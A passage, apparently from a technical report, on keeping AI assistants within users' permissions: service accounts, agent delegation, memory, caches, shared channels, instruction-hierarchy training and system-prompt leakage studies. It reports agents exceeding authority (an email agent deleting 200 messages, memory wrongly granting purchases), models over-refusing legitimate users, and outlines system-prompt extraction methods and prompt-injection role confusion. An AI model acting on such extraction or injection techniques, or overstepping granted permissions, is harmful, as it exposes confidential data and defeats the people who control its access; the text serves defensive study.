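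Evidence of how often this happens is limited. Tallam cites an attack that split legitimate requests into parts that were harmless separately but broke security policy together. It succeeded 71 percent of the time across 14 business scenarios, but combining identifying details was only one of its four methods, so the figure does not measure aggregation alone. Tallam also cites work by Li, in which AI agents used web searches to link anonymized interviews to particular people. Each search was harmless by itself, so this is closer to the budget example.

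Tallam considers the general problem unsolved and suggests partial remedies. Software can record which documents contributed to each answer, so that an auditor can examine the combination later. It can also track how information passes from one step to the next and block combinations that a policy forbids. For example, the company could stop the assistant from using both years' salary budgets in one answer to the analyst. But someone would have to foresee that combination, and the analyst could still ask for the two totals in separate conversations and compare them. Restricting next year's salary total would prevent the inference more reliably, but it would hide the figure from sales staff who need it for planning.

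## Tools, memory and shared conversations

The two budgets and the hiring plan passed through the permission filter on document search before the model read them. But an assistant can also obtain salary figures in ways that this filter doesn't cover, such as querying the payroll database, recalling an earlier conversation or reusing an answer it gave to somebody else.

### Delegated authority and service accounts

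When an agent calls a tool, the system behind the tool has to apply somebody's permissions. Under delegated authority, the request carries the user's identity, so a payroll database returns only what that user may read. Under a service account, the agent signs in as itself. Developers often give this account access to everything any user might need, because the same agent serves both payroll officers and sales staff.

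A service account can turn the assistant into a confused deputy, like the link-following software that Thornton tested. Suppose the analyst asks what raise the company has planned for her team. The model requests a payroll query, the application runs it under the assistant's account, and the database evaluates

P(assistant, payroll table) = permit

It returns the figures, and the assistant passes them on. Nobody has tricked the model. The database has applied its rule correctly, but to the wrong party. If the request had carried the analyst's identity, the database would have evaluated

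P(analyst, payroll table) = deny

and the model would have had no figures to repeat.

Developers sometimes keep the broad-access account and have the agent add a condition to each query, such as "only this user's department". AWS warned in *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (August 2026) that this creates a single point of failure. If a prompt injection changes the query, or the filtering code has a bug, the account can still read the whole table.

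Delegated authority can also be too broad. An agent with all the finance director's rights could open the pay document while arranging a lunch. AWS advises companies to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. A narrower grant limits the agent to

rights of the user ∩ rights the task needs

An agent arranging a lunch needs access to the calendar but not to payroll. A person or a system has to decide what access each task needs, and according to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), that decision may itself depend on a model.

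Service accounts still suit jobs without a user, such as overnight index updates, and data the whole company may read. For everything else, a delegated credential can also identify both the analyst and the agent, so an auditor can tell their actions apart. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, calls for software to use the user's context in access decisions and record it in audit trails.

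### Where the check runs

A check works only if the person it restricts can't change it. The analyst controls the software on her laptop, so she could modify it to leave out a filter or report a different department. A server can instead take her identity from a signed token, since any change to the token would invalidate the signature.

The system prompt cannot replace such a server. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that an approval step written as a prompt instruction is not equivalent to one in a policy enforcement point. Code at the enforcement point can hold the call until approval arrives.

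In an AWS example, sales and finance staff share an agent that looks up customer records. AWS describes this agent as "an orchestrator, not a gatekeeper". When a user signs in, an identity service issues tokens that include the user's department. AWS's software checks the access token's signature, expiry time, issuer and department before any of the agent's code runs. To query the customer database, the agent exchanges a second signed token for credentials that last 900 seconds. The access policy allows access only to records from the department named in those credentials.

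The agent's own account can't read the table, so a hijacked agent can't use it to get broader access. For Salesforce, an outside service that holds sales records, AWS exchanges the user's identity for a Salesforce token, and Salesforce applies its own sharing rules.

Document search is the weak point of this design because it relies on the agent's code to enforce permissions, which the rest of the design avoids. The agent adds the department filter itself, since AWS's access policies can't inspect the filter's content. AWS acknowledges this and suggests a separate document store for each department where a company needs stricter isolation.

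Checking authorization at each tool call protects against permission changes during a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues for this approach instead of granting broad trust at the start. If the payroll officer starts a long salary report at 8:55 and moves to marketing at 9:00, a check at the start would still allow a query at 9:10. A check on each call would refuse it, provided the database has the new permissions. Tallam also considers a check just before delivery, which would stop the officer from receiving figures the agent fetched at 8:58 but might waste the work already done.

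A per-call check is only as current as the credential it reads. In AWS's example, the identity service writes the department into the token when it issues it, so the officer's old token would still list "payroll" at 9:10. Short-lived credentials limit this delay and how long a stolen credential can be used. But an agent making ten calls a second could still make 9,000 calls with a credential that lasts 900 seconds. Tallam cites Parakhin's proposal to limit the number of operations instead of the time. With a limit of 50, an outdated credential would allow at most 50 calls, however fast the agent makes them.

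Software also has to refuse access when a check fails to run. On the company platform where Tallam saw sessions silently gain wider access, a second service reported success even when it had failed to apply a workspace's limits, so users believed they were working in an isolated space when they weren't. The engineers fixed this by letting users enter the workspace only if its limits had been applied. AWS's example is safer because the database denies access if the department is missing from the credentials.

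### Agents that call other agents

The assistant might pass part of the analyst's question to a second agent that prepares budgets for the finance department. If this budget agent uses its own service account and can identify the requester only as a trusted internal program, it will fetch the payroll total. Preserving permissions while agents retrieve data, delegate work and combine results is a problem even when nobody attacks the system. Tallam calls it authorization propagation.

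*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sets conditions for the credential that each agent presents. The credential should trace back to a grant by a person, and its rights should never widen from one agent to the next:

rights of the analyst ⊇ rights of the assistant ⊇ rights of the budget agent

The budget agent could then read payroll data for the finance director but not for the analyst. The credential should also work only for the program that received it, so that a thief can't use it, and the company should be able to revoke it.

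Revocation is harder when several people share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a design that revokes individual links between agents. A shared agent stays available as long as at least one independent chain of authorization remains valid, so removing the payroll officer's link would leave the finance director's access intact.

Tallam knows of no widely deployed system that fully solves delegation between agents, although some of the parts work well in tests. Prakash's token design lets each agent add restrictions but not remove them. Checking a token took 0.049 milliseconds, and the software rejected all 600 attacks. The tokens don't determine whether the analyst may see a conclusion that an agent drew from several permitted sources.

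### Facts that remain in memory

Suppose that at 8:50 the payroll officer asks about next year's raises, and the assistant answers from the pay document. At 11:00, after moving to marketing, the officer asks what the assistant said that morning. The search now excludes the pay document, but the answer is still in the conversation history, which the application adds to the context without a permission check.

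Repeating an answer to someone who has already read it does little harm. The risk is greater if the assistant saves the fact in persistent memory, which it keeps between conversations, and later retrieves it for the analyst. The pay document's ACL doesn't protect the saved fact unless the software copies the restriction along with it.

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, labels each memory with its audience, the people present when the agent recorded it. If V is the set of people who will see the next answer and A is a memory's audience, the agent may use that memory only if

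V ⊆ A

Material from one conversation can be used in another only if every current viewer belongs to the original conversation's audience. Under this rule in Liu's earlier *Authorization Before Context* (2026), a private conversation can draw on a group discussion that included the same person, but a group can't draw on a private conversation that excluded one of its members.

The later design extends the rule to summaries and other memories that combine several sources. If one fact has the audience {owner, officer, director} and another has {owner, officer, analyst}, a summary of both has the audience {owner, officer}. Anyone who wants to share it more widely has to approve that particular item. If the software can't identify everyone present, it uses only public memories.

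Liu tested two versions of the design on 10,000 synthetic conversation histories. None of the 200,000 contexts these versions produced contained a forbidden memory, while 82 percent of the contexts from a search that ignored audiences did. The software excludes forbidden memories by construction, so zero was the expected result and the recall figures are more informative.

| Method | Recall among the top five memories |
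|---|---|
| Search that ignores audiences | 0.674 |
| Separate memory for each session | 0.740 |
| Search first, then remove forbidden memories | 0.972 |
| Liu's two versions | 0.972 |

Restricting the search improved recall because facts about other people no longer displaced relevant ones. Removing forbidden memories after the search worked equally well here, but the histories had at most eight distracting facts and the search returned 20 candidates. More distracting facts could fill the candidate list and leave out relevant ones, as in post-filtering of documents.

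Liu had also hoped to show that the design prevents answers about the wrong person. The unrestricted search gave seven such answers in 9,984, and neither version of the design gave any. These were too few for the planned statistical test, so Liu reports that the study did not establish its combined hypothesis. The histories were synthetic, one model answered all the questions, and AI systems judged the answers that were not exact matches.

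The guarantee fails if the software mistakes one person for another, because it then applies the rule to the wrong audience. Liu's agent also has a single owner, who may see every memory, and a company assistant has no such person. The payroll officer would remain in the memory's audience after moving to marketing, because the officer was present at 8:50. A company would have to narrow that audience whenever the document's permissions change, or check the original document again before using the memory.

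### Cached answers

Some applications save answers in a cache and reuse them for similar questions, which avoids the cost of running the model again. If the payroll officer asks what raises the sales team will get and the analyst then asks almost the same thing, the cache might return the officer's answer to the analyst. The assistant wouldn't search any documents, so the permission filter wouldn't run.

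Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Query Similarity*, propose SafeCache, which uses similarity only to find a candidate answer. It then lists the conditions that made the answer safe, including who had authorization, and compares them with the new request. For M conditions, with mᵢ the best match for condition i on a scale from 0 to 1, the average mismatch is

(1/M) Σ (1 − mᵢ)

SafeCache checks separately for direct contradictions because the average mismatch can be low even when a request contradicts one of the conditions an answer depends on. If an answer depends on five conditions and the analyst's request matches all of them except authorization, the average mismatch is only 0.2, but the one contradiction still prevents direct reuse. The software sends uncertain cases to a verifier and generates a new answer if the verifier rejects the old one.

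SafeCache still has to extract the conditions correctly. A simpler method is to store answers separately for each user. *Building the Palmetto API* (2026) describes software that lets users of a shared computing cluster reuse each other's cached responses, because they are all allowed to see the same data. It notes that a cluster with stricter privacy settings would need a separate cache key for each user. Separate keys would prevent most reuse in a company assistant, but colleagues with identical permissions could safely share a cache if the software cleared it whenever those permissions or the documents changed.

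Model providers also cache their processing of repeated prompt text. *CacheProbe* (2026) recommends dividing these caches explicitly by tenant. It warns that OpenAI's cache-key setting only influences which server handles a request, so two customers' requests can still reach the same cache.

### Permissions that memory gets wrong

Memory may also contain the only record of what the agent is allowed to do. In February 2026, an email agent's software shortened its context and dropped the owner's instruction to ask before acting. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

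Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, cite this case and built a test called EAL-Bench to measure such errors. A writer model turns a series of workplace messages into memory. An executor model then receives only that memory and a request, and decides whether to act. A hidden program tracks the real permissions. The test covers purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. It uses seven writers and two executors, and involves no attacker.

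In one case, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee for up to $6,000, then limits the permission to lunches. A purchasing record later lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer treats this record as a new permission, and the executor places a $6,000 order for reception refreshments.

Executors carried out an average of 0.8 percent of unauthorized requests when writers read the whole history at once and stored structured records, and 27.7 percent when writers updated those records after each block of messages. Memory wrongly showed up to 45.4 percent of unauthorized requests as permitted. Executors acted on such errors in 99.0 percent of trials. After the researchers corrected the memory, executors carried out the unauthorized request in only one of 390 trials. The two executors made almost the same decisions from the same memory, so switching between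 them would have helped little.

| Defense | Unauthorized requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only records whose sources could all grant permission | 23.5% to 7.3% | 93.1% to 53.2% |
| Log each change and let ordinary code compute the current permissions | 23.4% to 9.3% | 93.0% to 68.6% |
| Rebuild memory from the full history every three blocks | 27.7% to 4.3% | 94.5% to 96.0% |
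| Tell the writer to record only an authorized approver's grants | 27.7% to 13.5% | 94.5% to 92.2% |

The first two rows pool all requests, while the last two average the three subject areas. After source filtering (first row), memory still listed 5.4 percent of unauthorized requests as authorized. A record can cite the right manager but misstate what the manager allowed, or omit that the manager later withdrew permission. The filter also deleted valid permissions that cited a colleague as well as the manager, which helps explain the large loss of legitimate actions.

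Rebuilding has the best results in the table, but it uses up to three times as much input for the writer, and its benefit can disappear quickly. In a small purchasing test, the rate of unauthorized actions was 2.5 percent when the rebuild came after the misleading messages and 48.1 percent when two more updates followed the rebuild. The instruction to the writer helped in purchasing and finance but raised the rate in cybersecurity from 10.5 to 20.4 percent, because more updates failed to save and old permissions stayed in force.

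These synthetic tests concern permission to act, not permission to read. Both kinds of permission are safest recorded outside the agent's memory. If the payroll database checks current permissions on each call, an agent that misremembers them still can't run an unauthorized query. A manager's approval in a chat message can't be checked this way until someone enters it in an outside record.

### One answer for several readers

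In a shared channel, an assistant may read a document using one person's access and show the answer to everyone. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a chief financial officer (CFO) who connects an agent to a Slack channel. A junior analyst asks about the compensation budget, the agent uses the CFO's access, and the whole channel learns the chief executive's salary. Kolhe proposes working out what every member may read before fetching anything.

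Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, and links this problem to four serious vulnerabilities from 2025. The link is loose, because checking the members of a channel would not have stopped those attacks. Three sent data to an attacker's server, and the fourth let an attacker impersonate a user. The CFO example involves no attacker and is a better argument for the remedy.

Suppose the analyst, the head of sales and a payroll officer share a channel. All three may read the 300 chunks of the staff handbook. The analyst and the head of sales may also read 200 chunks about sales, and the head of sales has another 100 for managers. The payroll officer has 400 payroll chunks, including the pay document. Under the intersection rule, the assistant may use only

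R(analyst) ∩ R(head of sales) ∩ R(payroll officer) = 300 chunks

where R is the set of chunks each person may read. The individual totals are 500, 600 and 700.

| Question in the channel | Using only the asker's permissions | Using the intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst: How does the company decide on raises? | Answers from the handbook | Answers from the handbook |
| Head of sales: What is this quarter's sales target? | Answers, and the payroll officer sees it | Finds nothing |
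| Payroll officer: What raises are planned? | Answers, and both sales staff see it | Finds nothing |

The rule prevents both disclosures, but the head of sales loses half of the usable material. The payroll officer has more access than either of the others, yet adding them to the channel reduces the number of usable chunks from 500 to 300. In a channel of several hundred people, little may remain beyond the handbook. A new member who can scroll back may also see answers that the assistant wrote for a smaller group.

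*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, distinguishes authority that requires everyone concerned from authority that requires only one of them, and warns against software that silently accepts just one. The intersection rule requires everyone, which is the safer default, though the payroll officer could still approve sharing one figure with the channel.

Private replies would keep the assistant more useful. *Harness-MU* (2026) plans a separate response for each user, and software supplies the authorization decisions as fixed facts. The plan includes an instruction to refuse politely without revealing the restricted content or who else may see it. The payroll officer could then see the planned raises privately while the analyst gets help from the handbook. To protect the figures fully, the application would have to generate the analyst's reply from a context that doesn't contain them.

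Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested a setup in which one model holds the confidential information and decides who gets it. Simulated users made legitimate requests, false claims of authorization and other attempts to get around the rules. The privacy score measures how well the model avoided unauthorized disclosure, and the utility score measures how well it served authorized users.

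| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol protected the information partly by failing to help people who were entitled to it. GLM-5.3 balanced privacy and helpfulness much better but still made some unauthorized disclosures. Information was harder to protect in long conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. Yang and colleagues recommend authorization checks outside the model, because a model that refuses the analyst's first request for the pay figures may still reveal them later in the conversation.

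## How models rank system instructions against other text

A company that lets the pay figures into the analyst's context has to rely on the model to keep them from her. The developer's rule against discussing pay then conflicts with the analyst's request for the figures. Model companies train their models to rank instructions by source and to follow the developer's in such cases.

### Roles in a single sequence of tokens

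An application sends the model a list of messages, each with a role that identifies its source. Software joins the messages into one sequence of tokens and inserts special marker tokens to show where each message starts and which role it has. The system prompt is the run of tokens that follows the system marker. If it has 400 tokens, ten retrieved chunks have 3,000 in total and the analyst's question has 12, the system prompt is about 12 percent of the sequence, and the rule about pay may be one line of that prompt.

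Users can't give their own messages a higher role, because the software inserts the role markers. But the model processes a marker as just another token and has to learn its significance from training, so the marker alone doesn't guarantee that the model will follow higher-role instructions.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, assigns each role a level of authority. OpenAI uses the term "system message" only for text it adds itself, so another company's system prompt goes in the developer role.

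| Role | Source of the text | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI | Overrides developers and users |
| Developer | The company that built the assistant | Overrides users |
| User | The analyst | Applies unless it conflicts with a higher level |
| Assistant | The model's earlier replies | None |
| Tool | Search results, database results and web pages | None, unless a higher level grants some |

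Root rules rank above all of these, and no message can override them. The ranks are a policy choice, and OpenAI has changed them. Until September 2025, it gave its fixed rules and system messages the same authority, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

Quoted text has no authority of its own, whatever the role of the message that contains it. If the analyst pastes an email into her question, the model should treat instructions in the email as information. The model may not correctly identify where the pasted text begins, so OpenAI advises developers to put such text in a block marked as untrusted or in a structured format such as JSON.

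The ranking also depends on the application labeling each piece of text with the right role. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats correct labeling as a security requirement, because training leads a model to give more influence to anything with a privileged label. A developer who pastes retrieved chunks into the system prompt gives them the same rank as the developer's own instructions.

System prompts usually define the model's role, safety policies, output format and tool use (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*). The pay assistant's prompt might set a polite tone, limit the assistant to questions about company policy, describe the payroll-query tool and forbid discussion of individual pay.

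Some developers also include credentials in the system prompt, despite OWASP's warning against it. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) repeats that warning. The model doesn't need the payroll database's password to request a query, because the tool's code can supply it when the query runs.

### Training a model to follow the higher role

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard training method at OpenAI. The paper argued that models often gave a developer's instructions no more priority than text from a stranger, and compared this to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges.

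The method starts with artificial conversations that contain instructions at different levels. In some, the lower-ranked instruction is compatible with the higher one. For example, the system prompt sets up a car-sales assistant, and the user asks it to reply in Spanish. In others, the two conflict, as when the user tries to turn it into a gardening helper.

The researchers then produce a target answer for each conversation. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into three parts and place the parts at different levels. The target answer is the same poem the model would write if it received the whole request at once. This teaches the model to follow lower-ranked instructions when nothing conflicts with them.

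When instructions conflict, the model should answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. For example, a system prompt might ask for the main verbs in a text that includes an instruction to print a greeting. The model should list the verbs in that instruction instead of following it. If the model can't give a useful answer without breaking the higher-ranked instruction, it should refuse.

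Wallace and colleagues collected answers for narrow tasks like this one by adding a system message that told the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the answers in which the model followed those instructions anyway. They then trained the model on the rest without the system message, so that it learned to behave as if the message were always there.

Finally, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples, first to imitate the desired answers and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. A comparison model had similar training without the hierarchy examples. The hierarchy improved resistance to system-prompt extraction by 63 percent. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, by more than 30 percent, although the researchers had left jailbreaks out of the examples.

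That second result is the better evidence that the model learned something general. But the researchers were testing their own method, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is now very old. They also tried writing the hierarchy into the system prompt of an ordinary model, which worked much less well than training, though using both was sometimes best.

The training made the model less helpful on some legitimate requests. The researchers wanted it to refuse requests for its system prompt but still answer basic questions about the prompt, such as whether it allowed the model to browse the web. After training, the model refused more of these questions. It also did worse on harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. On most other tests of ordinary requests, it was nearly as helpful as the comparison model.

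Models can also learn a ranking without examples designed to teach it. *When Context Gets Root* points out that modern training data includes many logs of earlier conversations, in which models nearly always followed the system prompt. A new model learns the same habit from these logs, and its own conversations may later train other models.

Researchers have since proposed finer rankings. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, compared with three or four in earlier published methods. Going from three levels to five raises the number of pairs of levels that can conflict from three to ten, and a model trained on only some of those pairs might handle the others badly.

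The method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on two answers to the same input x, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. The usual loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The five-level version also accounts for the severity of a violation, so a tool result that overrides a platform's safety rule counts more than a breach lower in the hierarchy.

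### Why the ranking is only a tendency

This kind of training makes the wrong answer less likely in the conversations it includes and, if the lesson generalizes, in similar ones. It doesn't make the wrong answer impossible. If a model reveals the pay figures with probability q each time someone asks, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one disclosure in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

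If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disclosure, 1,000 independent attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one. A persistent user can also look for phrasings that make each attempt much more likely to succeed. Wallace and colleagues expected their own models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. Two years later, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues got 296 of 363 models to reveal a secret from the system prompt at least once. They describe the instruction hierarchy as a training objective and not an architectural guarantee. Some of the models they tested may have had little training in it.

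The analyst's wording can't change the result of a database's permission check in this way. But databases once had a similar problem, because many web applications pasted users' text directly into database commands. Part of that text could then run as a command, in an attack called SQL injection. The usual fix is a prepared statement, which sends the command and the user's text separately so that the database treats the text as a value, whatever it contains. Language models have no such built-in separation between instructions and data (Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite work by Zverev and others on this). A model receives both in the same sequence and has to infer which is which.

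Models often infer a text's role from the wrong evidence. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how models represent that role internally. They placed ordinary web passages in each of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning (the working that some models write out before they answer).

They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical in every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. For each token t, it calculates

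P(role | hₜ)

where hₜ is the list of numbers that represents the token at a middle layer of the model.

Using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the researchers applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening. They changed only the markers, not the words.

| Markers on the conversation | Average probability that the reasoning text has the reasoning role |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
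| None | 83% |
| Everything marked as user text | 85% |

The last figure should have been close to zero if the model relied on the markers, but the text still registered as the model's own reasoning because it was written in that style. The result was similar for other roles. In 200 real conversations with four open models, users' messages still scored between 76 and 88 percent as user text after the researchers relabeled them as tool results. A retrieved email that sounds like a request may therefore register as a request from the user.

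Position seems to matter more than the marker for system prompts. The probability of the system role fell steadily with distance from the start of the context, and inserting system markers later had no effect. Ye and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that system prompts lose priority as they get longer. A rule about pay may get lower priority at the end of a long prompt than at the beginning.

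This confusion appears to affect what models do. In 1,000 tests with a command planted in a web page, an agent carried out the command 2 percent of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70 percent when it scored highest. The wording around the command varied, so it may have influenced the agent in other ways. The probe tests covered open models with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may represent roles more accurately. However, Ye and colleagues cite two earlier behavioral studies, both from 2025, that also suggest confusion about roles, because moving an instruction to a different role often left the model's output unchanged.

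Current models still resist many familiar attacks. Ye and colleagues attribute this to memorized patterns, which would explain why human testers can routinely defeat models with near-perfect benchmark scores. A model that relies on memorized patterns could also refuse legitimate requests. If it learned to reject every request for salary data, it would refuse the payroll officer as well as the analyst.

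A more basic remedy would build the role into every token's representation instead of relying on a marker at the start of the message. Wallace and colleagues suggested this in 2024, and several teams have since tried it. The probe can help check whether such a change separates the roles inside the model or only teaches it more attack patterns.

### When a model may withhold or deny its instructions

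Training teaches a model whose instructions to follow, but its makers also have to decide what it should say about those instructions. OpenAI compares the model to a customer-service agent who uses a training manual to answer questions but doesn't show it to customers.

By default, the model may tell users what it is, what it can do, how recent its knowledge is and which tools it has. It should keep the text of system and developer messages private, including paraphrases that would let someone reconstruct it. OpenAI encourages developers to mark which parts the model may share. In one of its examples, a shop's prompt contains a rule that the assistant can't give refunds, along with advice on sounding sympathetic about it. The developer allows the assistant to share the rule but not the advice, so it should tell customers who ask about refunds that it can't give them.

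OpenAI also wants the model to avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. If a user asks for the contents of the system message, the model should simply refuse. Saying that it can't reveal "the contents of the system message" breaks the rule, because that confirms there is one.

OpenAI treats refusing to answer differently from lying. Suppose a system message bans a particular word, and a user asks whether the instructions mention it. "Yes" would reveal the instruction and "no" would be false, so the model should decline to answer. OpenAI allows a false denial only as a last resort, when it is strictly necessary to protect information that a higher-level instruction has explicitly marked as confidential, or when the user is clearly acting in bad faith to trick the model into revealing its instructions. The exception exists because some questions are constructed so that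 even a refusal reveals the answer.

The 2025 rule is stricter than some of OpenAI's earlier training. In one example that Wallace and colleagues created in 2024, a user asks about the very first message of the chat, and the desired answer says it was the user's own message, as if the system prompt didn't exist. The 2025 rule would allow that answer only in the exceptional cases.

A separate rule covers instructions that change an answer without the user's knowledge. If a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should say it can't answer in miles and give the distance in kilometers, but it doesn't have to explain why. A developer can turn off this protection by marking the instruction as confidential, which may be the largest gap in the rules for users.

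For the pay assistant, the rules support a reply such as "I can't help with individual pay, but payroll can," but not telling the analyst that no pay document exists. OpenAI says its released models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, so a developer can't assume that the model will always make this distinction correctly. These rules come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI has updated the document twice since then, most recently in August 2026, and its summaries of the updates list no change to the confidentiality rule.

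### Secret and published prompts

Developers keep system prompts secret partly because a prompt may contain business logic that took months to refine and that a competitor could copy in minutes. Nayan and colleagues warn that a leaked prompt can also reveal how an application works, weaken its safety controls and make later attacks more precise. OpenAI notes that a detailed policy against revealing dangerous information can itself contain some of that information.

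The main argument for publishing system prompts is that it serves users' interests. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its assistant not to mention other stores and to steer customers toward its own products. This is ordinary commercial behavior, but a customer who thinks the assistant is a neutral adviser would want to know about it. Publishing the prompts would let customers, journalists and researchers look for such instructions.

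OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It says people should be able to see the important rules behind its models' behavior in its own consumer products, and it encourages but doesn't require outside developers to publish their policies. OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. Outsiders could check that promise more easily if they could read the messages.

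A published prompt is limited evidence, because the company could be using a different one. Many applications also assemble the prompt separately for each user, adding details such as the person's department, so the published version might omit the part that matters most.

System prompts are hard to keep secret. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues describe public collections of system prompts that strangers have extracted from Cursor, Devin and more than 30 other AI products. The collections have over 137,000 GitHub stars, which are roughly bookmarks. This weakens the security argument for secrecy more than the commercial one. A company may reasonably want to slow down copying, but a safety control that fails once someone reads the prompt is weak to begin with.

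A developer can keep the system prompt private and still write it as though users will read it. For example, the developer could instruct the pay assistant to refer all questions about individual pay to the payroll department. If that instruction leaked, it would reveal nothing about the analyst's raise, whereas an instruction not to mention that sales would get no raises in 2027 would reveal whether she was getting one.

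## How often system prompts leak and what reduces it

Developers have good reason to write system prompts as though users will read them. In 2026, researchers tested hundreds of models and more than a thousand working applications, and most leaked their instructions or a secret placed in those instructions.

Methods for extracting system prompts fall into a few publicly known categories. Users can ask for the instructions directly, or ask for them translated into another language or encoded in another notation or file format. They can use role play, giving the model a character or fictional setting in which disclosure seems appropriate. They can also question the model gradually, asking for only a little in each message.

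### A secret in 363 models

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues took their 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies through one interface, and fixed the list on October 6, 2026. Every model's short system prompt contained the same random 16-character string and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, steered by a researcher, then tried to talk each model into revealing the string. Software checked every reply for the string and hid the string from the agent, which therefore couldn't carry it into another conversation.

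The agent obtained the string from 296 of 363 models, or 82 percent. Another 50 never revealed it, and the researchers discarded the remaining 17, which were unavailable or did not reply in text. Of the 346 models that gave usable replies, 86 percent revealed the string. These included DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the agent's own model.

These figures don't measure how likely a single attempt is to succeed. The agent moved on once a model revealed the string, so weak models faced few attempts and resistant ones faced many. A model that reveals the string every time and one that reveals it once in a hundred conversations both count as one success. Measuring a rate would require sending every model the same requests, many times each.

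The order of the attempts also makes it hard to compare methods. The agent succeeded with 300 models, including four released after October 6, and 170 of those successes involved a language other than English. French accounted for 119 of the 170, but the agent tried French first, when the easiest models were still on the list.

The 50 remaining models withstood more pressure than the others. In the last phase of the campaign, about 2,700 conversations, or roughly 50 per remaining model, produced only one more success. But a model with a one-in-20 chance of revealing the string each time would still withstand 50 independent attempts about 8 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁰). An untried method might also work much better.

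The 50 include many of the largest companies' newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. This suggests that training has improved, though not steadily. GPT-5 did not leak its secret, but the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did.

The test was also artificial because the string was meaningless, and a model might disclose a recognizable password or salary less often. On the other hand, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues counted only exact copies, so their count excludes any partial or encoded disclosures.

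### Leakage from working applications

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 real-world applications from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent-building services of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The applications varied in subject, function and popularity. The researchers sent each application requests collected from public security communities and repeated each request ten times.

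The researchers couldn't see the real prompts, so they asked the developer to confirm a leak where possible. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if text with the same meaning appeared in at least seven of the ten replies and two researchers independently agreed that it was the system prompt. This rule misses an application that discloses its prompt one time in ten, even though a patient user could get the prompt by asking repeatedly. It could also accept a prompt that the model had invented, if the model invented much the same one each time.

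Between 81.0 and 93.5 percent of the applications leaked their system prompts, depending on the platform. Yang and colleagues anonymized the platforms in their results, so customers can't tell which did best.

About 52 percent of the leaking applications had instructions against disclosure. This doesn't show by itself whether such instructions help, because nobody knows how many of the applications that kept their prompts private had them too. But the figures do set a limit. Across all six platforms, 1,064 applications leaked and 136 did not, so about 553 leaked despite an instruction. Even if all 136 of the others had one, the share of applications with an instruction that leaked would be

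553 / (553 + 136) ≈ 80 percent

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people configure for a particular task. An earlier study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* by Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), assessed 14,904 of them for seven weaknesses. According to Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, 92.2 percent were vulnerable to prompt extraction, and only role-play attacks worked on a larger share. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) cites a five-month study of the 10,000 most popular GPTs, which found nearly 90 percent of system prompts exposed.

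| Study | What the researchers tested | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoppi Serpa and colleagues | 363 models with an invented secret | The exact secret in at least one reply | 81.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,200 applications on six platforms | The developer's confirmation, or matching text in 7 of 10 replies and agreement between two researchers | 88.7% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | 14,904 custom GPTs | Vulnerability to prompt extraction | 92.2% |

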